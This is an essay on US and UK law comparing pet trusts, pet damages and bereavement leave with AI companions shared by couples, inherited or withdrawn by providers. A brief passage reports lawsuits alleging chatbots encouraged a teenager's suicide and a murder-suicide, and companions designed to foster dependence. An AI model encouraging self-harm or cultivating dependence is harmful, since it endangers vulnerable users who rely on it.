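In 1990 the national commission that drafts model laws for American states added a pet trust provision to its Uniform Probate Code. It wrote another for the Uniform Trust Code in 2000. The later provision also lets a trust start while the owner is alive, for instance if she becomes too ill to look after the animal. Aflatooni counted 46 states with pet trust statutes in 2011, and according to Colligan Law's *Don't Forget Your Pet*, every state now has one.

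New York's statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Trusts for pets*, is typical. The owner gives money to a trustee, who must spend it on the animal unless the owner has directed otherwise. If the owner names no trustee, or the named trustee won't serve, a court appoints one. A second human, the enforcer, can take the trustee to court. The honorary trust failed because it had no such person. The animal still has no rights of its own. Maine's version, in the Maine Legislature's *Trust for care of animal*, lets anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare ask a court to appoint or remove an enforcer.

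A New York court can also reduce a fund that "substantially exceeds the amount required for the intended use". The trust ends when the last animal it covers dies, and whatever remains goes to the people or charities the owner chose, or to her estate if she chose none. Pet trusts in New York used to end after 21 years even if the animal was still alive, but legislators repealed that limit in 2010.

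### Leona Helmsley's dog

When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in August 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her Maltese, Trouble. She left the dog to her brother, who refused it. Trouble went to live in Florida with Carl Lekic, who managed one of Helmsley's hotels. Lekic put the cost of keeping the dog at $190,000 a year. CBS News' *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million* gives his budget: $100,000 for security, $60,000 for his own fee as guardian, $8,000 for grooming, up to $18,000 for medical care, $3,000 for miscellaneous expenses and $1,200 for food.

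On 30 April 2008, Manhattan judge Renee Roth cut the trust to $2 million and sent the other $10 million to Helmsley's charitable foundation, according to 6abc's *Leona Helmsley's well-heeled dog loses $10 million* (2008). The $2 million would cover Lekic's budget, including security, for about ten years, and Trouble was already nine, so Roth seems to have accepted that budget. The dog died in December 2010, aged twelve. The Helmsley trust received the remaining money but would not say how much, according to CBS News' *"Trouble", Leona Helmsley's millionaire heir dog, dies*.

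Scarpino (2014), in *Matter of Abels*, read a court's power to reduce a pet trust more narrowly than the Helmsley case might suggest. Lenore Abels left an estate of roughly $4.8 million. She wanted her housekeeper to go on living in her house with her cats, on $40,000 a year, and 33 animal charities to share what remained when the last cat died. One of her executors asked to sell the house, move the housekeeper and the two surviving cats somewhere cheaper, and cut the fund, perhaps to $372,000. Scarpino refused. He wrote that Helmsley's trust had held more than her own arrangements for Trouble required, whereas this executor wanted to change the arrangements. A court therefore measures the excess against the owner's instructions, so an owner can provide a house for her cats if she sets out the plan clearly enough.

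Helmsley's wishes for dogs in general had less effect. The mission statement she signed in 2004 for her much larger charitable trust put the care of dogs first. In *Matter of Helmsley*, Webber (2009) ruled that the trustees could spend the money on any charitable purpose, because the trust document itself gave them that discretion.

### When a couple share an AI companion

Pet trust and pet custody law assume a single animal that somebody has to house and feed. Much of an AI companion can exist in two places at once, which changes what a judge could usefully order.

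Owen and Ruth's dispute could be over an AI companion instead of their Labrador. Owen opened a ChatGPT account and pays for it. Ruth wrote the instructions that turned the assistant into a character called Juno. They have both talked to Juno for two years, usually separately. Now they are separating, and each wants to keep her. A judge could try to transfer the account to Ruth, order Owen to give her a copy of the conversations and persona instructions, or order him to delete everything.

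A transfer would conflict with the contract. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user may not make an account available to anyone else or assign his rights, and any attempt to assign them "will be void". Owen and Ruth were already breaking these terms by sharing an account before they fell out. In a separate policy, OpenAI tells anyone else who needs its products to open their own account. Dedicated companion apps have similar conditions. Chai Research's *End User License Agreement*, which covers the Chai app, grants a "non-transferable" licence with an exception for family sharing and volume purchases. ConductAtlas' *User May Not Assign Rights or Obligations*, an entry in a database of online contracts, reports clauses against assignment at 298 of 352 platforms.

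The judge could still order Owen to give Ruth the password. But OpenAI would not be a party to the case, and it could close the account for breach of its terms. Ruth would also get everything else Owen had typed into ChatGPT, including anything about his health or his taxes.

A copy is much easier. OpenAI's terms give the user ownership of his messages and the system's replies, as between him and the company, so OpenAI has little ground to object if Owen passes the transcripts on. A copy can work because, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) explains, memory sits outside the model in most current systems. Software stores past conversations and summaries, selects the relevant ones and supplies them to the model when the user writes. Ruth could open her own account, paste in the persona instructions and upload the records. As long as OpenAI still offered the same model, she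 would be talking to something close to the Juno she knew. The match would be imperfect, as Yezi found when she moved her companion to another app, but Owen would lose nothing.

Copying therefore removes most of the dispute over possession. Nobody has to buy anyone out or hold an auction, and the judge does not need the well-being standard to decide which home would suit Juno better. Owen would have a weak objection to there being two Junos, since the winner of a pet custody case gets the dog to himself only because a dog can't live in two homes at once.

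### Privacy between former partners

A better objection from Owen is that the transcripts contain what he told Juno about Ruth. Pet custody doesn't raise this problem, because a dog can't repeat what it has heard. A full copy of Juno's records would reveal each partner's confidences to the other during the separation, when they could do the most harm.

A judge could order a partial copy. Both partners would get the persona instructions and the conversations they had together, and each would get the conversations they had alone. Separating the conversations would be laborious, because nothing on a shared account reliably marks who was typing. The stored memories would be even harder to divide, because a summary that Juno's user "is worried about the marriage" could have come from either partner or both. Ruth might sensibly settle for the persona instructions and a short list of agreed memories,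 and rebuild the rest by talking to Juno.

Data protection law gives Ruth only limited help. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles a person to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, but the copy must not adversely affect the rights of others. Many of the passages about Ruth record what Owen said in confidence, so her right of access conflicts with his privacy.

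If both of them care more about secrecy than about Juno, the judge could order Owen to delete the account. apd.cat's *Deleting your OpenAI account deletes ChatGPT, API, and DALL·E* (2026) notes that deletion is irreversible and includes the conversation history and personalised settings. No judge would settle a dispute over a dog by having it put down. Deleting Juno is more reasonable, at least to anyone who thinks she feels nothing, but it still destroys something both partners valued. A judge should probably prefer deletion only when a partial copy is unworkable, and not while either side may need the records as evidence.

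Outsiders may want the records too. In the story at the centre of Cheong's chapter, a couple suing for custody of their grandson demand 28 years of conversations between the boy's guardian and his AI companion. Thakker notes that users lack the confidentiality they would have with a doctor or lawyer, and asks why someone who relies on a companion as on a spouse should not be able to opt in to the same privilege. Cheong would base protection on how sensitive the records are. American courts already give special protection to mobile phones, location records and conversations with therapists, and she considers protecting companion records a modest extension. Her approach is better because a judge could apply it without deciding whether Juno resembles a wife. But it would mainly limit outsiders' access, and Owen and Ruth would still have to settle how much of each other's conversations they may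 see.

### When the user dies

The same clauses against transfer apply when a user wants to leave a companion to a friend. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* explains how relatives can stop recurring charges after an account holder's death. A post on the company's forum, *In-Memoriam / Legacy Draft Access for Deceased Users*, asks OpenAI to let users choose people who would receive selected material once the company had confirmed the death. Google already has a tool that sends data from chosen services to up to ten people when an account becomes inactive. A commentator's blog, veda.ng, notes that Google's public help pages do not list the memory of its AI assistant, Gemini, among the data users can share this way.

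Most American states have a law, based on a 2015 model, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, on what executors can do with a dead person's digital property. Any choice the user made in the provider's own online tool comes first, then the user's will or similar document, then the provider's terms. An executor generally needs the user's consent to obtain the contents of private communications, and gets no greater rights in an account than the user had. It is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication, since the drafters had messages between people in mind. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover dead people's data and leaves the matter to each country.

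So a user who wants a friend to have her companion should not rely on the account. She can write her consent into her will. Better still, she can export the conversations and persona instructions while she is alive and store them where her executor will find them. The friend can then load them into his own account, as Ruth did.

### A trust for an AI companion

Some users may go further and want to pay for the companion to continue after they die. Pet trusts do this for animals, but the statutes would not cover an AI companion. New York's applies to a "designated domestic or pet animal", and Maine's to an animal alive during the owner's lifetime. Delaware's legislators expressly excluded plants and inanimate objects from their definition of an animal, though Aflatooni notes that the state has separate laws for trusts that maintain graves and monuments. Idaho looks more promising because its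 residents provide for pets through a general statute that allows a trust for a non-charitable purpose without any beneficiary, and keeping a companion running might qualify. Elsewhere, the user could set up an ordinary trust for a human, such as the friend who will go on talking to Juno.

The roles of trustee and enforcer would work for an AI companion with little change. An enforcer can check that the trustee pays the bills without knowing whether Juno has feelings. The fund would be small, because a subscription at $20 a month would cost $6,000 over 25 years. If someone left Juno $12 million, a judge would probably reduce the amount, as Roth did.

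Deciding when the trust ends is harder. Legislators could safely drop the 21-year limit for pets because even long-lived animals die. Software has no natural lifespan, so the user would have to choose an end date or tie the trust to a human life. She should also say what happens if the provider replaces the model, so that the trustee knows whether a newer model with Juno's memories still counts as Juno. Most people who loved GPT-4o would have said it doesn't.

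The main weakness of a trust for an AI companion is that it depends on the provider. A trustee looking after a dog can change shops or vets, but only OpenAI can keep a particular ChatGPT model running for its subscribers, and it has not promised to do so. Its terms allow it to discontinue its services if it gives notice and refunds whatever the customer has prepaid. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* say, "We do not promise to offer the Services forever". A trustee who had paid years in advance would get some money back but lose the companion. For most users outside Europe, the contract also caps OpenAI's liability at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, as far as local law permits.

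OpenAI makes European users a slightly better promise about notice. Outside Europe, it commits to thirty days' notice of changes to its terms that seriously disadvantage the user. The European commitment covers "changes that materially adversely impact you", under a heading that mentions both the terms and the services. A user could therefore argue that OpenAI must give thirty days' notice before retiring a model, twice what it gave for GPT-4o in January. Thirty days would help the user export records, but the notice would not keep the model running.

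A paid plan gives the account a little protection, because OpenAI reserves the right to close an account after a year of inactivity only if the user has no paid plan. But a trustee who signed in as the dead woman would break the rule against sharing, and if nobody signed in, Juno would go unused. A dog trust always buys something for the dog, but a chatbot does very little until somebody writes to it, so a trust without a living user would waste money unless the companion itself had some interest in continuing.

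A user can avoid relying on a provider by running a model on her own computer. Cheong mentions this option in a footnote but doubts that such a companion could match the memory and responsiveness of a commercial one. It would suit a trust well, because the trustee could own the machine, pay for electricity and repairs, and pass it on to the next person. Of all AI companions, one run this way is the closest to a dog in its legal position. GPT-4o's users never had this option because they did not have the model's weights.

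Otherwise the trustee needs a contract or legislation that obliges the provider to keep the companion available.

### Cheong's alternative to a legal status

Cheong argues against letting people marry AI systems. She proposes that people instead use contracts, powers of attorney, advance directives and modified trusts to get some of what marriage would give them. Her example is Brad, a wealthy novelist who lives in Maine. In his mid-forties he paid $5 million for Amer, a superintelligent companion with a lifelong warranty from the company Dotori. He has since adopted his orphaned nephew Christopher, now twelve, whom Amer has largely brought up. Brad's hands have begun to tremble and he forgets words. His lawyer wants to know who will make decisions for him and the boy, and Brad would like to name Amer for every role.

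Cheong points out that a pet trust is a poor fit for Brad because he wants Amer to give care, and Christopher is the one who needs support. She suggests that Brad amend his contract with Dotori so that Amer keeps operating as long as Christopher lives, and she thinks current law probably allows this. Amer could also decide on Christopher's expenses until he grows up, within limits Brad set in advance.

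She asks whether, if companions could own money and invest it as they chose, a thousand of them could pool it to buy an island or move markets. A company can own property too, but humans ultimately make its decisions. She therefore thinks a contract for continuity and a limited power over expenses may be as much as the law can reasonably offer for now.

The contract is the most useful part of this proposal because it would give Brad's trustee a promise to enforce, which a trust for Juno lacks. The loss of a companion has no obvious market price, so the contract should state what Dotori owes if it stops providing the service. Even then, Dotori might not be able to pay if it went bankrupt. The larger difficulty is that Brad was one of twenty customers and paid a fortune. Someone on a monthly subscription has to accept the provider's standard terms and has little chance of negotiating a lifetime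 guarantee. Private contracts would therefore protect the wealthiest customers but not most people in the #keep4o campaign.

Powers of attorney raise another problem, because the agent a person appoints to act for her owes her duties that a court can enforce. Cheong acknowledges that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services. A form naming Amer as agent would therefore probably fail. Brad could appoint a human and instruct that person to consult Amer, which would give him some of what he wants. Cheong claims only that these documents would partly meet his needs, and she asks legislators to specify, under strict conditions, which functions such systems may perform in medical decisions.

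### An AI as health care proxy

A health care proxy is someone a patient has chosen to make medical decisions if she becomes unable to. Huntington (2026), in *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, asks lawmakers and family law scholars to debate whether people can give this role to an AI companion.

The demand is easy to understand because, if a patient has not chosen anyone, the decision usually falls to a spouse or the nearest relatives, who may be the wrong people. Cheong describes the case of Sharon Kowalski, who suffered severe brain injuries in a car accident in 1983. Her parents became her guardians and shut out her partner, Karen Thompson, who fought for nearly eight years before a Minnesota court made her guardian. Other patients, whom doctors call "unbefriended", have no one to speak for them. Cheong also cites research in which about one in four American adults reported estrangement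 from a close relative. For some of these people, an AI companion may hold the fullest record of what they wanted.

But besides remembering the patient's wishes, a proxy must apply them to a situation the patient may never have imagined, question the doctors, and answer for the decision if someone challenges it. A court cannot hold a companion responsible, and its provider might have changed the model since the patient chose it. It seems wiser to let a human decide, even one a court has to appoint, and to treat the companion's records as evidence.

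Similarly, OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using the system's output about a person to make medical or other important decisions about that person. A human proxy who asked ChatGPT what an unconscious friend would want, and followed the answer, would breach the terms. The rule covers only what the system generates, so the proxy could still read what the friend had typed herself.

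## Compensation for the emotional loss of a pet or an AI companion

If Brad's contract with Dotori did not say what the company owed him for losing Amer, a court would have to set the amount, which might be very low. Pet owners already have this problem. An owner whose dog dies through someone else's carelessness can sue, but in most American states she recovers roughly what the dog would have sold for.

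### What an owner recovers for a dead pet

Damages can be economic, covering losses with a price such as a vet's bill, or non-economic, covering losses such as grief or lost companionship. The law firm Venable (2025) explains that because pets are property, most states do not compensate an owner's distress when someone harms a pet through negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

Suppose a careless driver hits a dog that cost its owner $1,500. She pays a vet $480 to try to save it, but it dies. A jury free to compensate her grief would award $20,000. Under the ordinary rule she gets $1,980, and perhaps less if the dog was old, because few people would pay $1,500 for an old dog.

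When a dog has no market price, some judges estimate its "actual value". In *Strickland v. Medlen*, the leading Texas ruling, Willett (2013) lists what can count, including the purchase price, vaccinations, training and breeding potential. He also cites an 1891 case about three poisoned Newfoundlands. They would have sold for $5 each, but the court upheld an award of $25 each because they were useful. One of them barked differently depending on whether a man, a woman or a child was approaching. Texas law lets owners recover for a useful skill like this, but not for the loss of a dog's company.

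### Why the Texas Supreme Court refused to compensate grief

In June 2009 a mixed-breed dog called Avery escaped from the Medlen family's garden, and Fort Worth animal control picked him up. Jeremy Medlen went to fetch him but did not have enough money for the fees, so the shelter hung a "hold for owner" tag on the cage. A shelter worker, Carla Strickland, put Avery on the euthanasia list by mistake. When Medlen and his two children came back for him, they learned that he had been put down.

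The trial judge dismissed the family's suit. An appeals court revived it in 2011, reasoning that Texans could already recover the sentimental value of some lost property and that a dog was property. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in 2013. Willett, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the family's grief was real but held that only legislators could allow damages for it.

His most persuasive reason was that Texas law compensates people for the lost companionship of a spouse, parent or child, but not of a brother, a grandparent, a stepchild or a best friend. The Medlens were asking for compensation they could not have received if Strickland had negligently killed Jeremy's brother. Other states also exclude people who were plainly close to the victim. Browning's *Leaving Pawprints on Our Hearts* reports that courts in Indiana and Hawaii refused fiancées, while New Hampshire's highest court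 let one recover for the distress of witnessing a death.

Browning, a retired Texas judge, thinks the law should compensate people who see their pets killed. He could fairly say that denying compensation to fiancées does not justify denying it to dog owners. But judges decide one case at a time, and a judge who compensated the dog owner first would be putting her ahead of the bereaved brother.

Willett also doubted that judges could draw a sensible line between animals, and asked whether goldfish, pythons and cockatiels would qualify if dogs did. This argument is less convincing, because legislators often draw such lines, as they did in the pet custody statutes. Willett conceded that a court could draw one too, but he thought the legislature should do it.

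His argument about the amounts was stronger. The owner of a show champion worth $20,000 could recover at most $20,000 under the ordinary rule, while the owner of a frail fifteen-year-old dog with no market value could sue for an unlimited sum. Owners of valuable dogs would therefore have a reason to tell the court that their dogs had no market value and that they loved them.

Kennel clubs, vets and insurers had warned the court that compensating grief would raise the cost of keeping pets. They argued that vets would charge more to cover the risk of lawsuits, and that poorer owners would skip treatment or have sick animals put down. Willett found this persuasive, although the prediction came from groups whose members would pay the damages.

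The Medlens' cleverest argument compared Avery to an heirloom. Since 1963, Texans have been able to recover the sentimental value of irreplaceable family keepsakes, such as a wedding veil. The Medlens argued that they could have claimed Avery's sentimental value if they had had him stuffed and somebody had then destroyed him, so they should be able to claim it for the loss of the living pet. Willett replied that an heirloom matters for the nostalgia it evokes, whereas attachment to a pet grows over time and depends on the companionship it provides. That is an odd reason to award less for the pet. His stronger argument was that heirloom claims would affect the public far less than pet claims.

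### States that have allowed more

Tennessee's legislators dealt with several of these worries in 2000 by passing the T-Bo Law, named after a state senator's Shih Tzu. As Willett described it in 2013, the law allowed up to $5,000 in non-economic damages when someone killed a pet negligently or on purpose. It covered only domesticated dogs and cats, and only the owner or caretaker could claim. It exempted vets and animal shelters from liability for negligence. The Medlens would have received nothing for their grief in Tennessee either, because a shelter worker caused Avery's death.

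Hawaii offers some evidence that generous rules don't produce a flood of lawsuits. For about sixteen years, its courts allowed people to recover for emotional distress over damaged property, including pets. According to a passage quoted in *Chattel or Child*, an article on the legal status of companion animals, this led to a single published case about a companion animal. Published cases leave out settled claims and don't show whether vets raised their prices, but a flood of lawsuits would probably have led to more than one published case.

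Courts and legislators are more willing to compensate owners for grief when someone harms an animal deliberately. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, rejects damages for grief when someone injures a pet negligently, but not when someone harms an animal to distress its owner. Illinois allows damages for distress in cases of aggravated cruelty or torture. A California court upheld damages for the distress David and Joyce Plotnik suffered after a man named Meihaus struck their dog with a bat. Claims Journal (2012) reports that, after a judge reduced the jury's awards, David was due about $58,000 and Joyce about $100,000, though these sums also covered other losses, including the dog's surgery. Because deliberate cruelty is easier to avoid than veterinary mistakes, this exception does little to raise the cost of keeping pets.

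### DeBlase v. Hill

On 4 July 2023 Nan DeBlase was crossing a street in Brooklyn with her son Trevor's dachshund, Duke, on a leash. Mitchell Hill drove through a stop sign and turned towards them. Nan ran out of the way, but the car killed Duke in front of her. She and Trevor sued for $1,979.84 in economic losses and for their distress.

New York appeals courts had long refused to compensate distress over a pet, as in *Jason v. Parks* (1996). But under the state's "zone of danger" rule, a person can recover damages for distress if she was in danger and saw a member of her immediate family die or suffer serious injury. In 2021, New York's highest court extended this rule to a grandmother who had seen her granddaughter die. The court considered grandparents' special legal status, changes in social norms, and common sense.

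In June 2025 the trial judge in *DeBlase v Hill* (Maslow, 2025) applied the same considerations to a dog named Duke. He cited New York's pet custody and pet trust statutes, and the hotels and airlines that now accept pets, and concluded that a family dog could count as immediate family. But he allowed a claim for emotional distress only if a negligent driver kills the pet while the claimant is holding its leash, and the claimant sees it happen and is in danger too. Nan met these conditions and can ask a jury to compensate her distress, even though she didn't own Duke. Trevor, who owned him, had not been there, so he could recover Duke's value, the vet's bills and any burial or memorial costs, but nothing for his grief.

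The ruling and Tennessee's statute would give very different results for the $1,500 dog, again assuming a jury that values the owner's grief at $20,000:

| Rule | Price and vet's bill | Grief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $1,980 | Nothing | $1,980 |
| Tennessee's statute as of 2013 | $1,980 | $5,000 | $6,980 |
| *DeBlase*, owner was elsewhere | $1,980 | Nothing | $1,980 |
| *DeBlase*, owner was holding the leash | $1,980 | $20,000 | $21,980 |

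It is hard to see why the leash should matter so much, since no judge would ask whether a grandmother had been holding the child's hand. Maslow explained that the leash made Duke an extension of Nan's own presence. He also used it to distinguish two appeal rulings against people whose dogs had been killed by drivers. In one, nothing showed that the dog had been on a leash, and in the other a dog walker was holding the leash. A higher court may think this distinction too fine. *Dog declared immediate family member by New York Judge* (dvm360, July 2025) reported that the case was under appeal, and no decision seems to have appeared since.

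According to the New York State Veterinary Medical Society's *Court rules some non-economic damages for loss of pet*, members of both houses of the state legislature have introduced bills to allow such damages many times, but the bills have not progressed. The society opposes them and fears that Maslow's narrow ruling will lead to broader ones.

In February 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to let one of the owners of a cat killed by a self-cleaning litter box recover for emotional distress as a bystander. Tushnet's *Deadly automatic litterbox might be falsely advertised as “safe”* (2026) explains that she had only seen the machine moving and unplugged it, so she had not been in danger. The judge also ruled out damages for distress or lost companionship under her other claims. But he let the owners sue for false advertising, because the manufacturer had described the box as safe to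 run unsupervised. The box was a Christmas present, so they had not relied on the advertising to buy it, but it was enough that they had relied on the advertising when they accepted the box and used it at home.

### When somebody else destroys an AI companion

Pet cases are most useful as a guide when an outsider destroys an AI companion that the user keeps on her own computer. Suppose Ruth keeps her companion, Juno, on her computer, and a repair shop carelessly wipes the disk. Ruth owned the computer and her records, and the shop had a duty to handle them with care. Under the ordinary rule, she could recover the cost of restoring the software and any surviving records, but nothing for her grief.

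Ruth could instead claim the lost conversations as keepsakes. A Texas judge might accept that two years of messages resemble a bundle of love letters, which have little value except sentiment. This is uncertain, because Willett called the heirloom exception narrow. Ruth would also have to describe Juno as a memento, although she misses Juno's company. She might recover more for the lost messages than for the lost companionship, just as the Medlens might have recovered more for a stuffed dog than for a living one.

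The *DeBlase* exception would not help Ruth, since a wiped disk puts nobody in physical danger. Most states have a looser test for witnesses, which Browning traces to a 1968 California case. Judges consider whether the claimant was near the accident, whether she perceived it as it happened, and whether she was closely related to the victim. In 2020 a California court let parents sue after they had watched on their phones, through a linked camera, as someone abused their child. Ruth might therefore persuade a judge that seeing Juno's deletion on a screen counts as witnessing it, but she could not show that Juno was a close relative.

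Ruth's chances would be better if Owen had deleted Juno to hurt her. A person can sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress when someone intentionally or recklessly causes them severe distress through outrageous conduct. Ruth would have to prove what Owen did and why, but not that she owned Juno or that Juno could feel anything. A message in which he threatened to delete Juno would be strong evidence. This claim would require less new law than any other a user might bring over a lost companion.

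Whoever is to blame, the defendant will ask why Ruth did not keep a backup, because courts generally reduce damages for losses that a claimant could reasonably have avoided. Ruth could have copied her records onto a memory stick, an option that a dog's owner doesn't have.

### When the provider withdraws it

Most people who have lost an AI companion lost it because the provider changed or withdrew it, as with GPT-4o. This is very different from Hill destroying Trevor's dog, because OpenAI owned the model it withdrew. A closer comparison is a riding school that sells a horse one of its pupils has come to love. The pupil may be heartbroken, but the school has not wronged her unless it promised to keep the horse.

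To claim negligence, a user would have to show that the provider breached a duty of care. A planned retirement is deliberate, and the contract usually allows it, so she could hardly argue that the decision itself was careless. She could argue that a provider which knows people depend on a companion must take care in how it retires it, for instance by giving them enough notice to save their records and prepare. That would have been a reasonable complaint about OpenAI's abrupt first withdrawal of GPT-4o, and a weaker one about the second, which OpenAI announced in advance. But a judge would have to recognise a new duty and then award damages for grief, which most judges refuse to do even when a driver has run a stop sign and killed a pet.

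A contract claim would be difficult because OpenAI's terms let the company discontinue its services. Even if Ruth proved a breach, the terms' cap on liability outside Europe would normally limit her to a year's fees, or $240 at $20 a month. If a jury valued her grief at $20,000, the cap would reduce that amount by nearly 99%.

American courts also tend to refuse damages for distress over a broken contract, except when distress is the obvious result of the breach. Funerals are the usual example. Maslow cites a 1979 New York case in which a woman arranged a funeral for her dog and found a dead cat in the casket. The judge awarded her damages for shock and mental anguish. If Dotori switched Amer off despite the lifelong warranty, Brad could argue that his distress was just as predictable. Dotori's lawyers would reply that the same judge relied on a distinction between a dog, which returns its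 owner's affection, and an inanimate thing, which only receives it. The court might then have to decide whether Amer had ever returned Brad's affection.

A claim for deceptive advertising would avoid that question. The litter box case shows that a customer can sue over a false statement even though she can't recover for her cat's companionship. For an AI companion, the statement might be a promise that it would always be there. Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" is a weaker example, because the fifteen days GPT-4o's users got might count as plenty. A user who won would probably get back part of her subscription fees, which would not compensate her for losing the companion.

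The provider might also lose a companion by accident, for instance by erasing a user's stored memories during an update. This is closest to Avery's death, because the provider, like the shelter, was looking after something that mattered to someone else. A judge would more easily find the provider at fault. But the Medlens lost even though nobody disputed the shelter's mistake, and they had not signed a contract capping liability.

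Legislators could follow Tennessee and allow a fixed sum for the loss of an AI companion. Willett's objections would be stronger for AI companions than for pets. Deciding which chatbots count as companions is harder than deciding which animals count as pets, since many people grow attached to a general assistant. The total damages would also be much larger, because a provider that retires a model takes it away from all its users at once, whereas a careless driver usually kills one dog. If 100,000 people each claimed Tennessee's $5,000, one retirement would cost $500 million. A small provider could not pay that, and a large one might keep an outdated model running to avoid paying, even if the model was harming some of its users.

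### Lawsuits that blame the attachment

Families have already sued AI companies over harm they say chatbots caused. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, writes that Google and the companion company Character.AI had recently settled a Florida suit brought by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself. The boy had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, which his mother said had encouraged his suicide. Others had brought similar suits against the two companies in New York, Texas and Colorado. A California suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, pending in early 2026, alleged that ChatGPT had helped encourage a mentally ill man to kill his mother and himself.

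These suits concern what a chatbot said to someone, and none seeks compensation for the loss of a chatbot. The Florida case also settled without a final ruling on whether the companies were liable. Even if judges accepted claims like these, they could still reject Ruth's for reasons largely unrelated to how much anyone loved a chatbot.

The claimant in the Florida case was a mother whose son had died, and American law has long let parents sue over a child's wrongful death. A jury would have had to assess her loss of her son rather than his loss of a chatbot. His attachment to the chatbot mattered because it helped to explain how the harm came about. The alleged wrong is also more familiar than withdrawing a companion, since a company can be liable for selling a dangerous product but generally has no duty to keep selling a product. Gordon-Tapiero argues in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*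 that a companion designed to maximise engagement and encourage dependence could count as defectively designed, and that a company which knows its companion harms vulnerable users should at least warn them.

Ruth could try to combine the two claims by arguing that the provider had designed Juno to make her dependent, and that her breakdown when it withdrew Juno was a foreseeable result. Her complaint would then be about the design, and the withdrawal would only be when the harm became obvious. She would need medical evidence, and her claim would be much stronger if she had been hospitalised than if she had cried for a week.

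To argue that the model was defective, a user would have to describe her relationship with it as an injury. Many GPT-4o users would refuse, since their campaign was partly against the stigma of having loved a chatbot. The argument also would not get them what they wanted, the model's return, because a judge who agreed that it was defective would have no reason to order the company to restore it.

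## Leave from work after a pet dies or an AI companion is withdrawn

Someone whose pet has died or whose AI companion has been withdrawn may have to be at work the next morning. Bereavement leave laws give employees a few days off after the death of someone close to them. Legislators have been extending these laws to more relationships, and some have tried to add pets, but none has yet succeeded in the United States. 簡 (2026) reported in November, in *毛孩生病也能請假 紐約州擬推寵物有薪病假法案*, that no state requires employers to give leave specifically for a pet's illness or death.

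### How bereavement leave works

A bereavement leave law must specify which relationships count, what event starts the leave, how many days the employee gets, whether they are paid, and what proof the employer can ask for. In California, for example, an employee who has worked for at least 30 days for an employer with five or more staff can take up to five days off after a family member dies (CalMatters, 2026). She can spread the days out but must use them within three months. Pay depends on the employer's bereavement policy. If there is none, the leave can be unpaid, though she may use any holiday or sick leave she has saved. The employer can ask for proof of the death, such as a death certificate, a published obituary or a letter from a funeral home, and must keep it confidential.

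Some bereavement leave laws don't require a death. Illinois gives employees up to ten unpaid days off after a relative's death, a miscarriage, a failed round of fertility treatment or an adoption that falls through. From April 2027, women in Britain who lose a pregnancy before 24 weeks, and their partners, will have a right to up to two weeks of unpaid leave. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *No one should have to fight for time to grieve* (2026) includes unsuccessful IVF embryo transfers among these losses.

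Legislators have therefore accepted that people can mourn someone they never met, so it would be inconsistent to reject leave for an AI companion just because nobody has died. But a doctor or an adoption agency can confirm that a pregnancy or an adoption ended. To protect the employee's privacy, Illinois forbids the employer to ask which of these events took place.

### Chosen family in California and Britain

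In September 2026 California extended bereavement leave to cover one "designated person" through SB 1149 (Chapter 679, Statutes of 2026). An employee will be able to name that person when she asks for the leave, which helps people whose closest ties are to a friend or an unregistered partner. Under the state's usual timetable, the law takes effect in January 2027. LegiScan's *CA SB1149* (2026) records that it passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 76 to 0.

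The new definition of a designated person covers "any individual" who is a blood relative or "whose association with the employee is the equivalent of a family relationship". It does not include the word "human". Many dog owners would say that their dog fits this description, and the forum members who wear rings for their AI partners would say the same of those partners.

A court would almost certainly still require a human. In American statutes "individual" normally means a human being, and a federal appeals court relied on that meaning in 2022 when it ruled that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law. California's legislators also name animals when they want to cover them, as they did in the pet custody statute. The death certificates and obituaries they list as proof also suggest that they meant humans.

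SB 1149 is relevant to unusual attachments mainly because it doesn't require an employee to prove how close she was to her designated person. She may have to prove that the person died, but her employer mostly has to take her word about the relationship. The employer's main protection against abuse is that it can limit her to one designated person in any twelve months.

The British government considered a similar step. Doyle Clayton's *Government consults on leave for bereavement including pregnancy loss* describes a choice between covering immediate family, extended family and "chosen family", which would have included close friends. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), one option would have based eligibility on how important the dead person had been in the employee's life, whatever their formal relationship. The consultation drew more than 1,900 responses, and the Department for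 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2025) says that they broadly favoured the most generous options. Ministers nevertheless chose a closed list of partners, parents, adult children and siblings, with their step, half, adoptive, foster and kinship equivalents. From April 2027, British employees will have a right to leave when any of these relatives dies, even one they rarely saw, but not when a close friend dies.

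### What has happened to the American pet leave bills

The three main state proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ in what they would have given pet owners.

| | Illinois SB 1670 | Missouri HB 3207 | New York A791 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the leave | The death of a pet the employee owns | The death of an employee's pet | A pet's need for diagnosis, treatment or preventive care |
| Length | Up to 5 working days, or 10 in a year if more than one pet dies | At least 3 days | No extra days; the employee uses her existing sick leave |
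| Pay | None | At least 1 day | Full sick pay |
| Proof | The employer may ask for confirmation, for example from a vet | The employer may ask for a vet's certificate or other proof of ownership | Largely the employee's word |
| Time limit | 60 days after she learns of the death | 30 days after the death | Not applicable |
| Position in December 2026 | No recorded progress since February 2025 | Dead | Never left committee |

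The Illinois General Assembly's *SB1670* (2025) would add pets to the state's existing bereavement law. On 5 February 2025, the day the bill was introduced, senators sent it to the committee that assigns bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 1670* (2025) still listed that as the latest action in April 2026, fourteen months later. The bill will lapse when the current assembly's term ends in January 2027.

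The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 3207* was the only one of the three to offer paid time for mourning, and would have applied to employers with ten or more staff. It went to a committee on 15 May 2026 and died the same day, according to BillTrack50's *HB3207* (2026). It never had much chance, because the year before, Missouri's legislators had cut back a paid sick leave law that voters had approved for workers themselves, according to Safety+Health's *Missouri governor signs bill that claws back sick leave provisions*.

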